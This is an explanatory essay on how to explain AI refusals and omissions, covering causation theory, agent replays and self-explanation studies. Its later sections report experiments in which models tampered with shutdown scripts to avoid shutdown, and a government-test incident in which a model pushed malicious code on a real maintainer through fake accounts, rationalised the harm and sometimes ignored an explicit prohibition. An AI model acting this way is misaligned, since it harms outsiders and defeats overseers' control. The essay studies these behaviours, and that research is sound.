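Anthropic and OpenAI are firmer that a model should disclose a refusal than that it should explain one. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to tell users what it can't help with, "even if it can't say why", so that they can seek help elsewhere. Claude may withhold its reasons when that seems prudent, as long as it is open about not helping. Anthropic counts it as a fault to give a watered-down answer without an explanation, which rules out the kind of reply that Zheng and colleagues' participants preferred. Another fault is judging a request harmful from superficial features, as the assistant may have done with "kill".

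OpenAI wants its models to be explicit when they can't follow an instruction, with an exception for privileged information. It also promises transparency about the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour, but says it provides this mainly through the published Model Spec. The programmer can learn from those general rules that his question was acceptable, but not why the assistant refused it. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Model Spec in August 2026.

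OpenAI's post *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the Model Spec as partly a target, not a claim that its models already behave that way perfectly.

The main argument for withholding detail is that a precise account of what triggers a refusal could help someone reword a harmful request without changing its aim. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their own work carries a similar risk, since a detailed account of refusals could help adversaries understand how models decline requests. They therefore analysed how refusals are phrased without exposing how safety systems work.

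The reply is that legitimate users need to know the reason for a refusal to correct an error. The programmer can't contest a refusal if he doesn't know whether it came from his wording, his account or a rule about violence. Secrecy may also hinder him more than it hinders a determined attacker, who has a stronger incentive to keep trying. But publishing a boundary would spare every attacker the work of finding it, and a provider may be able to detect the repeated attempts that finding it requires.

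The argument for secrecy is strongest for the exact trigger of a safeguard against serious harm. It is much weaker for a broad policy category, which reveals little about where the boundary lies. For borderline cases, a provider could let a reviewer see the details and correct any mistake without showing those details to the user. The argument hardly applies when the obstacle is a login or a missing tool or document. Telling the tenant that the chatbot doesn't have her boiler's manual wouldn't help anyone get around a safeguard, and she would know to look for the manual herself.

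## Explaining actions that were not taken

Suppose a translator uses an AI agent that reads her email, and she has told it to send an alert to her phone about anything urgent. On 3 March her electricity company emails her a bill that is due on 10 March. The agent files the bill without alerting her, she pays late, and the company charges her £20. The agent also didn't translate the bill into Welsh or forward it to her sister, but nobody would ask why. At any moment there are countless things a system isn't doing, and it is difficult to say why only a few of them matter. Philosophers call this the selection problem.

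Asking what the agent could have done rules out few of the actions it did not take, since it could have forwarded the bill as easily as it could have sent a warning. The missing warning stands out because the translator may have expected one, since the agent warned her about her last five bills. Her instruction may also have required one, and the company that sells the agent may have had a duty to provide one if its contract promises deadline alerts.

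People can pick out an omission because it broke a habit or because it breached a duty, and either reason can apply without the other. The philosopher Helen Beebee (2004), in *Causing and Nothingness*, describes Flora, who usually waters her neighbour's orchids as a favour. When she stops and they die, people pick out her omission because she broke a habit, although she had no duty to water them. When an old tree falls on some rare flowers, people pick out the park ranger who had a duty to inspect it and didn't, even if it was the ranger's first day and there was no habit to break.

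The reason someone expected an action also suggests where to look for an explanation. If the translator expected a warning because she got one in February, the investigator can compare the two months. *Contrastive explanation and the many absences problem* (Lavelle and Botterill, 2013) uses an adapted version of Lipton's difference condition to decide which absences belong in an explanation. If February's email gave the due date in the message and March's gave it only in an attached PDF, that difference could explain the missing warning. The agent's lack of access to her bank account could not, because it had no access in February either.

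### The missing warning and the late fee

Explaining why the agent did not warn the translator is different from showing that its silence cost her £20. A broken alert tool might fully explain the silence. But if she had already read the bill and had no money until 15 March, a warning would not have saved her the fee. The investigator can run the agent again with a working tool, but can't observe what the translator would have done if warned. Judging whether the fee depended on the warning therefore requires evidence about her, such as whether she reads her alerts and how much money was in her account.

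Philosophers disagree about whether an omission can cause harm, and their usual example is a plant that nobody watered. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2018) discusses a version in which a homeowner goes on holiday in hot, dry weather, her neighbour does not water her flowers, and they die. The flowers would have lived if the neighbour had watered them, but they would also have lived if a stranger on the other side of the world had come and watered them, and few people would say that the stranger caused their death.

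Beebee's solution is to deny that omissions cause anything. She holds that causation relates events, and a watering that never took place is not an event. She also doesn't think a promise or a habit could make one person's omission a cause and another's not, because people's standards differ and causal facts should not depend on them. She still accepts that the orchids died because Flora failed to water them. On her view, an explanation can be true by describing what would have happened if Flora had watered them. It is equally true that they died because the stranger failed to water them, but this is useless to someone who wants to know whom to blame.

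One difficulty for Beebee is that people deny that the flowers died because of the stranger's omission, rather than just finding it unhelpful to mention. *Error Theories of Absence Causation Are Not (Yet) Adequately Motivated* rejects a range of arguments for views like hers, including the argument that they assume fewer things exist.

Sarah McGrath's 2005 account keeps the ordinary judgement by making norms part of causation. The neighbour's omission caused the flowers to die if the neighbour was supposed to water them, but the stranger's omission did not, because the stranger was not supposed to. These norms need not be moral. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that there are also norms for how hearts and car engines should work, and an email agent can fall short of a norm of that kind without being morally at fault.

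Halpern and Hitchcock try to represent the whole disagreement in one model. Let H be 1 if the weather is hot, W be 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers, and D be 1 if they die. Then D = H × (1 − W). Three situations matter:

| Situation | Weather | Neighbour | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Hot | Does not water | Die |
| Alternative that tests the weather | Cool | Does not water | Live |
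| Alternative that tests the omission | Hot | Waters | Live |

Something counts as a cause only if the alternative used to test it is at least as normal as what happened. The more normal the alternative, the better the cause. If the neighbour promised to water the flowers and didn't, watering them would have been at least as normal as not watering them, so the omission is a cause. A stranger's omission is not a cause, because it would have been less normal for a stranger to water them. Someone who agrees with Beebee can rank every omission as more normal than acting, so that no omissions are causes. Those who think all omissions are causes can rank acting and not acting as equally normal, but they then have to accept the stranger's omission as a cause too.

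Some evidence supports the ranking as a description of how people judge. Halpern and Hitchcock recount an experiment by Knobe and Fraser in which a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving none for an important message. Only assistants were allowed to take pens. On a scale from −3 to 3, people's agreement that the professor caused the problem averaged 2.2, and their agreement that the assistant caused it averaged −1.2.

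The model does not determine which ranking is correct, and Halpern and Hitchcock did not intend it to. A difficult case is a neighbour who promised to water the flowers but is known to be unreliable. They guess that people would see this neighbour as less of a cause and hold the homeowner partly responsible for choosing badly. People could likewise hold a translator partly responsible if she relied on an agent that she knew often missed bills. *Absence and Abnormality* goes further, arguing that two influential versions of the appeal to norms have counterexamples.

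In *Causal Contextualism*, Jonathan Schaffer makes contrast part of the causal claim. In his example, a railway switch can send a train onto a broken track, a slow track or a fast track, and someone sets it to slow. Setting it to slow rather than broken caused the passengers to arrive. Setting it to slow rather than fast did not cause them to arrive, but it did cause them to arrive late. A full causal claim therefore has four parts, which Schaffer writes as "c rather than C* causes e rather than E*".

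On this account, an omission can be something that did happen, contrasted with something that did not. The translator paid late rather than on time because the agent filed the bill rather than sending an alert, not because it filed the bill rather than deleting it. This avoids treating an absence as a strange kind of event, but it doesn't solve the selection problem alone, because the stranger also did something rather than water the flowers. Schaffer relies on context to supply the relevant alternatives. He cites a famine that an Indian peasant might blame on drought, while the World Food Authority might blame it on the government's failure to store food. He admits that there is no obvious general procedure for working out the contrasts from the context.

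Someone investigating the email agent can leave much of this dispute unresolved. All sides agree on what would have happened if the agent had sent an alert. Why it did not send one is a separate question that the investigator can examine with tests.

### Four tests for the missing warning

Suppose the investigator has the agent's log and can rerun the agent on a copy of the mailbox as it stood on 3 March. The agent's behaviour may vary between runs, so each test needs several.

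If an agent gave no warning about a due date in a PDF attached to an email, the log should show whether it opened the email and the PDF. If it never opened the PDF, the investigator can copy the due date into the email itself and run the agent again. A warning in the new runs would show that the agent's silence depended on where the date was, but not whether the agent was unable to read PDFs or just didn't open this one. If the log shows that the agent did read the date, it may still have given the date no weight among forty other emails.

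The investigator can test whether the alert tool works by sending an alert directly, without the agent. If the alert arrives, that shows only that the tool works today, so records of other alerts from 3 March are better evidence of whether it worked then. If the tool was down that day, no warning could have reached her. That still wouldn't explain why the agent didn't try to send one, unless it had already received an error saying that the tool was unavailable.

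**Did the instruction cover the case?** The translator asked for alerts about "anything urgent", and a bill due in a week may not count. The investigator can add "including all bills" to the instruction and run the agent again. If it now sends a warning, the wording made the difference. That result doesn't show whether the agent misread the original instruction or the translator gave an unclear one. If the agent still sends none, something else was enough to prevent a warning.

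**Did the agent make an attempt?** If the log shows a failed call to the alert tool, the agent tried to warn her, and the error message may explain the failure. If the call succeeded, the next place to check is her phone, where she may have muted the alerts. If the log is complete and shows no call, the agent did not try. The log might also contain a note declining to handle financial messages, which would make the inaction a refusal.

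If the date was available, the tool worked, the instruction covered bills and the agent made no attempt to act, the investigator has ruled out the obvious obstacles but has not explained the inaction. The next step is to vary the email, for example by adding "final notice" to the subject line.

Several obstacles may each have been enough. Suppose the agent did not open the PDF and the alert tool was also down:

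| | Tool down | Tool repaired |
|---|---|---|
| **Date only in the PDF** | No warning | No warning |
| **Date in the message** | No warning | Warning |

When two obstacles would each prevent a warning on their own, removing only one changes nothing, as with a refusal that has two sufficient causes. It is safer to start from a version of the task with every obstacle removed and then restore each one separately. With four obstacles, this takes five versions instead of the 16 needed to cover every combination, but it misses obstacles that prevent a warning only when they occur together.

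A reader of the log can still tell the two problems apart. If it shows no call to the tool, the agent never tried because it hadn't opened the PDF, and an attempt would have failed because the tool was broken. The translator needs both problems fixed before her next bill.

### Asking a planner "why not?"

Some systems can give a more definite answer because they work from an explicit description of the task. An automated planner receives a starting situation, a goal, a quantity to minimise, and a list of possible actions with their required conditions, effects and durations. It looks for the sequence of actions that reaches the goal with the lowest total of that quantity. To answer "why didn't you do B?", an investigator requires the plan to include B, runs the planner again and compares the two results. The new plan may have a higher total, or there may be no plan that includes B and reaches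 the goal.

Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, use a delivery task as an example. A driver must take meat to a butcher and cereals to a grocer. Driving takes 10 minutes from the depot to the grocer, 15 from the grocer to the butcher, and 20 from the depot to the butcher over a bridge that only small trucks can cross. Meat spoils after 21 minutes without refrigeration. The planner chooses the small refrigerated truck. Requiring each of the others instead gives these results:

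| Truck | Best route | Driving time |
|---|---|---|
| Small, refrigerated | Grocer, then butcher | 25 minutes |
| Small, unrefrigerated | Butcher, then grocer | 35 minutes |
| Large, unrefrigerated | None | No plan |

"It would take ten minutes longer" answers why the planner did not use the small unrefrigerated truck, but not why that truck is slower. To find out, Krarup and colleagues remove one detail of the task, plan again with and without the requirement, and measure how much of the gap disappears:

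share explained = 1 − (gap after the removal / original gap)

Without the limit on how long meat keeps, both small trucks can take the 25-minute route. The gap falls from 10 to 0, so the limit explains all of it. For the large truck, removing the bridge's weight limit makes the delivery possible but still leaves it ten minutes slower than the original plan, so the weight limit is only part of the explanation. Removing a limit should also not change how long the original plan takes. Cancelling the meat delivery would close the gap too, but only by making the whole job easier.

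These answers depend on an accurate description of the task. "No plan" means that no plan exists under the listed conditions, so a missing road or a wrong driving time would make the answer wrong. The comparison also assumes that the planner finds the lowest-cost plan each time. Otherwise, a higher cost might result from a poor search. An investigator must be able to read and edit the task description, which is an input, but does not need to see how the planner searches. The email agent has no such description. Ordering it to send an alert can show that it is able to, but there are no plan costs to compare for sending the alert and staying silent.

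Krarup and colleagues wanted to know whether people explain plans in a similar way. They asked 20 online participants two questions about each of four tasks and collected 160 written explanations. They classed 123 as causal, because these gave a reason for the difference, and 37 as merely descriptive, such as "more steps are involved". In 151 of the 160 explanations (94 per cent), coders found at least one detail of the task that the planner could remove. Of the 265 details that people cited, 60 per cent explained the whole gap and 18 per cent explained none of it. In a task about a satellite, for instance, several people blamed the time needed to switch on a second camera, although the satellite could do other things in the meantime.

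The researchers also expected people to give a single cause, but only 71 of the 151 explanations did, a proportion not significantly different from half. Almost any explanation that mentions a feature of the task would count towards the 94 per cent figure, so it is less impressive than it looks. In their statistical tests, the researchers treated the 160 explanations as independent, although each person wrote eight. The study examined explanations that people wrote, so it doesn't show whether a planner's explanations would help anyone.

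### Breached duties among several agents

When several agents work together, it can be unclear whose inaction to examine. Du and Chen's (2026) accident-investigation system, Audita, deals with this by requiring the operator to register each agent's duties in advance. Its causal model has a variable for every recorded message and an absence variable for every required action that an agent failed to take. For example, if a supervisor should have halted a machine before a worker went near it but didn't, the model includes an absence variable for the supervisor, but none for agents that had no duty to halt the machine.

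Audita first discards any command whose effects never reached the accident. It then looks for the smallest set of changes that would have prevented the accident and gives each item in the set a grade:

grade = 1 / (number of items changed + number held fixed)

A missing halt gets a grade of 1 if that halt alone would have prevented the accident. If two commands were each enough to cause the accident, both would have to change to prevent it, so each gets ½. Audita then replays the incident with the changes to check that the accident no longer happens. It reports breaches of duty separately from causes, so it can find that a supervisor broke a rule but that the breach did not contribute to the accident.

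Du and Chen tested Audita on simulated accidents modelled on public records of robot accidents. They measured error as the total difference between the reported grades and the correct ones. On accidents caused by an omission, Audita's error was 0, while language models that read the log and named a culprit had an error of 0.5. Without the registered duties, Audita's error was also 0.5.

In a further 74 simulated incidents, a worker was struck during maintenance because nobody had issued a halt. Audita attributed the accident only to the missing halt every time. The language models attributed it to an innocent agent in 67 to 100 per cent of runs, unless the researchers listed the silent supervisor as a suspect. A log mostly records what agents did, so a reader can easily overlook one that did nothing.

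Du and Chen also ran teams of language models on school mathematics problems and deliberately added some faults. Without access to the correct answers, Audita had an error of 0.16, compared with 0.59 for a language model acting as judge and 0.22 for the best alternative method. Audita did no better than the language-model judges on 184 recorded failures that it could not replay. It named the right agent 41 per cent of the time, compared with 41 to 51 per cent for the judges.

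The correct grades in these tests rest on the same theory of responsibility that Audita uses, so the results show that it calculates such grades accurately, but not that a court or an engineer would agree with them. Du and Chen also found that changing only the standard of duty, while keeping the causal facts the same, changed the verdict on who was culpable in 70 per cent of cases. Audita treats the missing halt as a cause of the accident but does not explain why the supervisor did not issue it. Finding out why would take tests like those for the email agent.

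### What people want to know when a robot does not act

*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) begins with a user who asks a kitchen robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher. The robot is close to the table, but it leaves the cups there and goes to open the dishwasher. One possible explanation is that it can't open the door while holding anything. This answers "why didn't you pick up the cups first?" by giving a condition that picking them up would have left unmet, much as the planner's answer did for the trucks.

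Wang and colleagues described six surprising situations of this kind to 33 students and academics, each of whom read at least three. For each point by which people were more surprised on a five-point scale, the odds that they wanted an explanation were 3.3 times as high. They also rated how useful different explanations were, from 1 to 5:

| What the explanation contained | Average rating |
|---|---|
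| The circumstances that mattered to the decision | 4.4 |
| The same circumstances and an unnecessary further action | 4.1 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.9 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.3 |
| Its overall goal | 1.6 |
| Only the action itself | 1.5 |

The preference for a few relevant circumstances over a long list fits the idea that an explanation should leave out whatever does not separate fact from foil. But participants read about the robot instead of watching it, and rated the explanations' usefulness without having to use them. The study also covered surprising actions in general, not only omissions. Akalin and Riveiro (2025), in *Let Me Explain Why I didn't Take the Action You Wanted!*, studied omissions more directly by comparing modalities in which a robot could explain why it had not done what a person wanted.

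Wang and colleagues propose that a robot should explain itself whenever the user would not expect its next action to come after its last one. This rule would catch the trip to the dishwasher. It could easily miss the email agent's omission, because filing a bill after reading it is not surprising, and the translator had no reason to ask about a warning until the company charged her. To catch it, the agent would need a list of the actions it is supposed to take, with a deadline for each.

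## Replaying an agent's task with one condition changed

Adding "including all bills" to the translator's instruction and running her email agent again is a small controlled replay. The investigator reconstructs the original task, changes one instruction or fact, runs both versions many times and compares how often the behaviour occurs in each. Rival explanations often predict different rates, so the comparison can be evidence against one but not another.

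Both versions of the task need the same model, tools, time limit, starting point and rule for deciding whether the conduct occurred. The environment also has to respond to a given action in the same way in both. The agent's steps can differ. If the new wording leads the agent to open an attachment it would otherwise have skipped, everything it does afterwards may differ, and those differences are effects of the change.

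### Why some models resisted shutdown

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a notice warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. Palisade had instructed the model in the prompt to allow the shutdown, but the model could tamper with the shutdown script and carry on. In Palisade's first results, from May 2025, OpenAI's codex-mini tampered with the script in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro never tampered with it when given that instruction, but did in 9 runs when Palisade left the instruction out.

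The models may have tampered with the shutdown to protect themselves, or because the prompt contained two incompatible instructions, to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that made finishing impossible, without ranking them. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, tested the second explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) by adding a clear statement that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task. With that statement added, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini stopped tampering.

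This weakens the idea that these models protect themselves regardless of the prompt. It doesn't show that ambiguity was the whole cause, because the new wording both ranked the instructions and made the order to accept shutdown firmer. A model with a mild tendency to keep itself running might obey the firmer order. Rerunning the task with a more emphatic version of Palisade's original sentence, but no ranking, would help separate the two effects.

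Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish replied for Palisade in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), which covered more models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5. Clearer and stronger instructions affected how often the models resisted, but some still tampered with the script when the prompt explicitly told them not to interfere. The highest rate of resistance in any condition was 97 per cent. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than in the user's message. The instruction is equally clear in either place, so its clarity can't explain the difference.

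Palisade also found more resistance when the prompt told a model that it would never run again after the shutdown. This fits self-preservation, but it also fits trying to finish the task, since a model that never runs again can't finish its maths problems. So the replies count against ambiguity as a complete explanation, but they don't establish what else explains the resistance.

### An attack during a government test

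In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a real incident to explain. It had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a practice network. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model instead submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

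UK AISI's *Incident Report* reports unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off.

The model may have attacked a stranger because it had no permitted way to complete its task. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a mistake in the instructions had put the intended route off limits, which made the task very difficult or impossible to solve within the rules. Replaying the task with the mistake corrected would show whether the blocked route led the model to look elsewhere, but not why it attacked someone rather than giving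 up.

Another explanation is that the model thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. During the run, it had called the people it was targeting "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation for AISI by telling the model that the maintainer was not part of the exercise.

### Telling the model that the target was real

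Järviniemi and colleagues started their replay just before the model submitted the malicious code. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software running the model periodically replaces the earlier text with a summary. The researchers generated a summary for that moment, edited it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI model made up the replies from websites and tools, so nothing reached the internet.

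The edits added as many as 16 pieces of information, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was working on the real internet. The researchers ran the task 25 times with no additions, 25 times with two, 25 times with four, and so on up to 16, for a total of 225 runs per model. They also asked the model direct questions at the same point, such as whether attacking would harm a real person.

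The additions changed Mythos 5's answers but not its behaviour. With about four of them in place, most of its answers described an attack as harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

They emphasise the three runs in which the model ignored an explicit prohibition, which is a fair warning about safety, but the 22 in which it obeyed matter just as much for explaining its conduct. Telling the model that the maintainer was real did not reduce the attacks, so it was not attacking only because nobody had told it. The prohibition usually did stop the attacks, so the model was able to abandon a plan it had started. The results support a narrower explanation, that at this stage of the task the model usually responded to an order about what it was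 allowed to do, but not to information about whom it would hurt.

The model might have read the information and dismissed it as part of the exercise. Its answers to the direct questions are evidence against this, but asking a question also changes the conditions, because it draws attention to something the model might not consider while working. Depending on the model, the reasoning raised the possibility of harm in only 11 to 57 per cent of attacking runs.

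The wording of the question also mattered. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were the only models with a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its conclusions were influenced by what would let it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 treated the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was not a person, although many human developers use such assistants. It made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability probably doesn't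 explain them.

All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and the researchers count this as further evidence. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real and people searching for bad arguments would find most of them on the side of the false conclusion. Better evidence comes from asking Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn of the replays with all 16 additions. As the work went on, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this.

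### What else the edits changed

Even without added information, the replay differed from the original incident. The software's summary had used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and services, and Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these with neutral terms in every version. The attacks continued anyway, so the misleading words were not necessary at this late stage. They may have helped steer the model towards the maintainer earlier, but the replay can't test that because it begins after the model had chosen its target.

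The researchers also chose a random, compatible combination of additions for each run and averaged the results. The averages show what happens as the amount of information grows, but not the effect of any single sentence. An inserted statement can also contradict the rest of the summary. Mythos 5's reasoning sometimes mentioned these contradictions, so a run with the prohibition tests both how the model responds to an order and how it handles a confusing document. In ordinary use, such an order would usually come from the operator or the user, not from a summary of the model's own work.

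The starting point seems to matter a great deal. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) sums up the investigations by saying that recognising harm early reduced attacks, but that models almost never stopped an attack once it had begun. AISI's other experiment used 100 invented scenarios that started earlier, after the model had failed to solve a security challenge by permitted means. These are the shares of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

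| Developer | Model | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 often continued the attack in the replays of the incident, but they almost never tried to deliver the code when they had to start an attack themselves. Part of the gap arises because preparing an attack counted as continuing it in the replays, while the table includes only attempts to deliver the code. The scenarios also differed. Still, a model that won't start an attack may well continue one that is already under way according to its own notes.

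A model can also have an attack rate of zero because of practical obstacles. When GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 did not go through with an attack, they mainly cited such obstacles in their reasoning, while Opus 5 mainly cited harm or said that attacking was out of scope. Replaying the same scenarios without the obstacles would test these stated reasons. Models that held back only because of the obstacles should attack more often.

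### Why the newer models did better

Opus 5.5 attacked nobody in either experiment. Explaining why Mythos 5 attacked but Opus 5.5 did not means comparing two systems given the same task. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI says the newer models may have been cautious because they recognised a test.

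Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2 per cent of the runs in AISI's invented scenarios, while the newer Anthropic models' reasoning did so much more often. Training could have changed both the models' conduct and their alertness to tests, so both explanations remain possible. It would help to compare the same model in versions of a scenario that look more and less like a test. If Opus 5.5 attacked more often in the more realistic version, its good record would be partly due to recognising tests.

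Recognising a simulation can distort results in the opposite direction, because a model may attack freely if it thinks nothing is real. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly identified its tool results as fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their main analysis of the incident. But they don't think evaluators should excuse bad conduct whenever a model describes its surroundings as simulated, since Mythos 5 described a real person that way.

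### Whether the change would have prevented this attack

All these results are about how often something happens. The maintainer might ask the narrower question of whether a given change would have prevented the attack on that occasion, which can have a very different answer.

Suppose a model attacks in 60 per cent of runs with the original prompt and 50 per cent with a changed one. Suppose also that each run's outcome depends on a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 100, and that the model attacks with the original prompt when the number is below 60. With the changed prompt, it might attack when the number is below 50. The change would then prevent only the attacks with numbers from 50 to 60, which are one in six (17 per cent) of the original attacks. But the model might instead attack when the number is 50 or above. The change would then prevent every original attack with a number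 below 50, which is five in six (83 per cent), while causing new attacks in runs that would have been harmless.

Both possibilities produce exactly the same rates, so no number of replays can tell them apart. Galhotra and colleagues had the same problem when calculating the necessity score for a loan decision, and could often give only a range.

The range narrows to a single figure when the conduct happens in every run. If Mythos 5 always continues with the 16 additions, and continues in 12 per cent of runs once the summary also contains the prohibition, then the prohibition would have prevented 88 per cent of those attacks, however chance affects individual runs. The figure is approximate because 3 runs out of 25 are compatible with a true rate of continuing from about 3 to 31 per cent. It applies only to replays from that edited summary. The same prohibition might have had a different effect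 in the original incident, days of work earlier or with different notes.

In other cases, narrowing the range requires an assumption about how the randomness in one version relates to the randomness in the other. Some methods infer random draws that are consistent with each token (a word or piece of a word) the model wrote, then reuse those draws with the changed prompt. These methods need the probabilities the model gave to the possible tokens, which someone who can only query the model may not get.

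Pona, Kazemi and colleagues argue in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) that reusing the same randomness for each token works poorly for agents. An agent can carry out the same action in many different words, and one token can mean different things in different contexts, so the results may be biased or meaningless. They instead use high-level features of the action, which for the incident might be whether the agent attacks, asks for help or gives up. An investigator can estimate how often each kind of action occurs by running the agent repeatedly and classifying what it does, without seeing the token probabilities. The answer for a single run still depends on the assumption about chance. In the example above, the answer is 17 per cent if we assume that the changed prompt never turns a harmless run into an attack.

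An investigator can also find the point in a run where chance affected the outcome. She keeps the model's reasoning fixed up to a chosen sentence and has the model continue from there many times. The outcome was largely settled by that sentence if nearly every continuation leads to the same action, such as an attack, and still open if the continuations split evenly. The service has to let her supply the start of the model's reasoning, which goes beyond ordinary query access.

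In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues applied this kind of resampling to scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone. Replacing sentences about self-preservation with freshly sampled ones had little effect on how often the model resorted to blackmail, so most of the variation between runs came from something else. They also found that sentences written by the researchers had smaller and less stable effects than sentences the model had produced itself. AISI also wrote its own additions to the summary, so Mythos 5 might have responded differently if it had discovered for itself that the maintainer was real.

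## Asking a model to explain its own choice

A doctor asks a language model whether a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high or low risk of heart disease, and it answers "high". She asks what would have made it answer "low", and it replies that a blood pressure of 110 would have. The reply is a self-explanation, a model's own statement of why it produced an output. The example comes from *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025).

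Like reasoning text, the reply comes from the same process as the answer. Nothing in that process requires the reply to depend on whatever led to "high", and the model had not processed the case with the lower blood pressure. The doctor can test the explanation by resubmitting the patient's details with the blood pressure changed to 110. If the answer is still "high", the explanation was false, even if it sounded sensible.

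She should run the test in a new conversation. In the old one, the model's input would include its first answer and its claim about 110, and either could affect the second answer.

A valid edit may still explain very little. The model could have replied that it would answer "low" for a 30-year-old woman with perfect blood pressure and cholesterol. That is probably true, but it doesn't tell the doctor what counted against this patient. The doctor needs an edit that is also close to minimal.

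### Comparing the model's edit with the nearest one

Queries alone can rarely show that an edit is the smallest that works, but Mayne and colleagues made this possible with three yes-or-no tasks so small that they could submit every possible input:

- **Income:** whether someone earns more than $50,000, given age and education (1,920 combinations).
- **House prices:** whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 combinations).
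- **Heart disease:** whether a patient has it, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 combinations).

They tested Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. Once a model had answered for every combination, the researchers had a complete map of its decision boundary, the line separating inputs that get one answer from those that get the other. They could then look up whether any proposed edit was valid and find the nearest valid edit.

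Their distance formula resembles the one for loan applications, but it divides each change by the feature's full range and averages the results over the p features:

d(z, z′) = (1/p) Σₖ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / rangeₖ

The excess distance of a valid edit is its distance from the original minus the distance of the nearest valid edit. Suppose a model predicts that a 40-year-old with an associate's degree earns less than $50,000, and the nearest edit that moves the prediction above $50,000 is a bachelor's degree, one step up a 23-step scale. Its distance is (0 + 1/23)/2, or 0.02. If the model instead proposes a 50-year-old with a doctorate, the distance is (10/79 + 4/23)/2, or 0.15, so the excess distance is 0.13.

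Each model had to revise every input in two ways. One prompt asked only for a revision that would have changed its answer. The other asked for the smallest such revision and explained the distance formula. Averaged over the seven models, the results were:

| Task | Any edit: valid | Any edit: excess distance | Smallest edit: valid | Smallest edit: excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
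| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

On the income task, average validity fell from 97.14 to 36.30 per cent when the prompt asked for the smallest edit. Across all tasks, the share of answers that were a nearest valid edit rose only from 2.89 to 14.9 per cent.

When models were not asked for a small edit, they often made changes so large that they were almost bound to work. When o3 had to revise a house so that it would cost more than $1.5 million, 46 per cent of its answers were the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. When asked for the smallest edit, the models usually stopped short of the boundary. The small edits that did work were mostly for inputs already close to it.

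If the model's decision boundary was unstable, valid edits could have looked invalid. To check, Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways and gave every version to Llama 3.3 70B at temperature 1, which makes its answers vary more. The answers were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4 per cent of the edits that originally failed also failed under all 50 wordings. Instability therefore explains few of the failures in this check, which covered only one model and one task.

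Trouble with the distance formula doesn't explain the failures either, at least for the reasoning models. When asked which of four houses was closest to a given one, o3 was always right, but 50 to 68 per cent of its smallest edits were invalid, depending on the task.

The reasoning text of DeepSeek-R1 70B suggests another cause. In 30 samples that the researchers read, the model calculated distances correctly but treated the boundary as if it belonged to another system, and its reasoning never addressed how it would answer the revised question. Instructing it to predict its own answer for at least five candidates raised validity on house prices only from 21 to 23 per cent.

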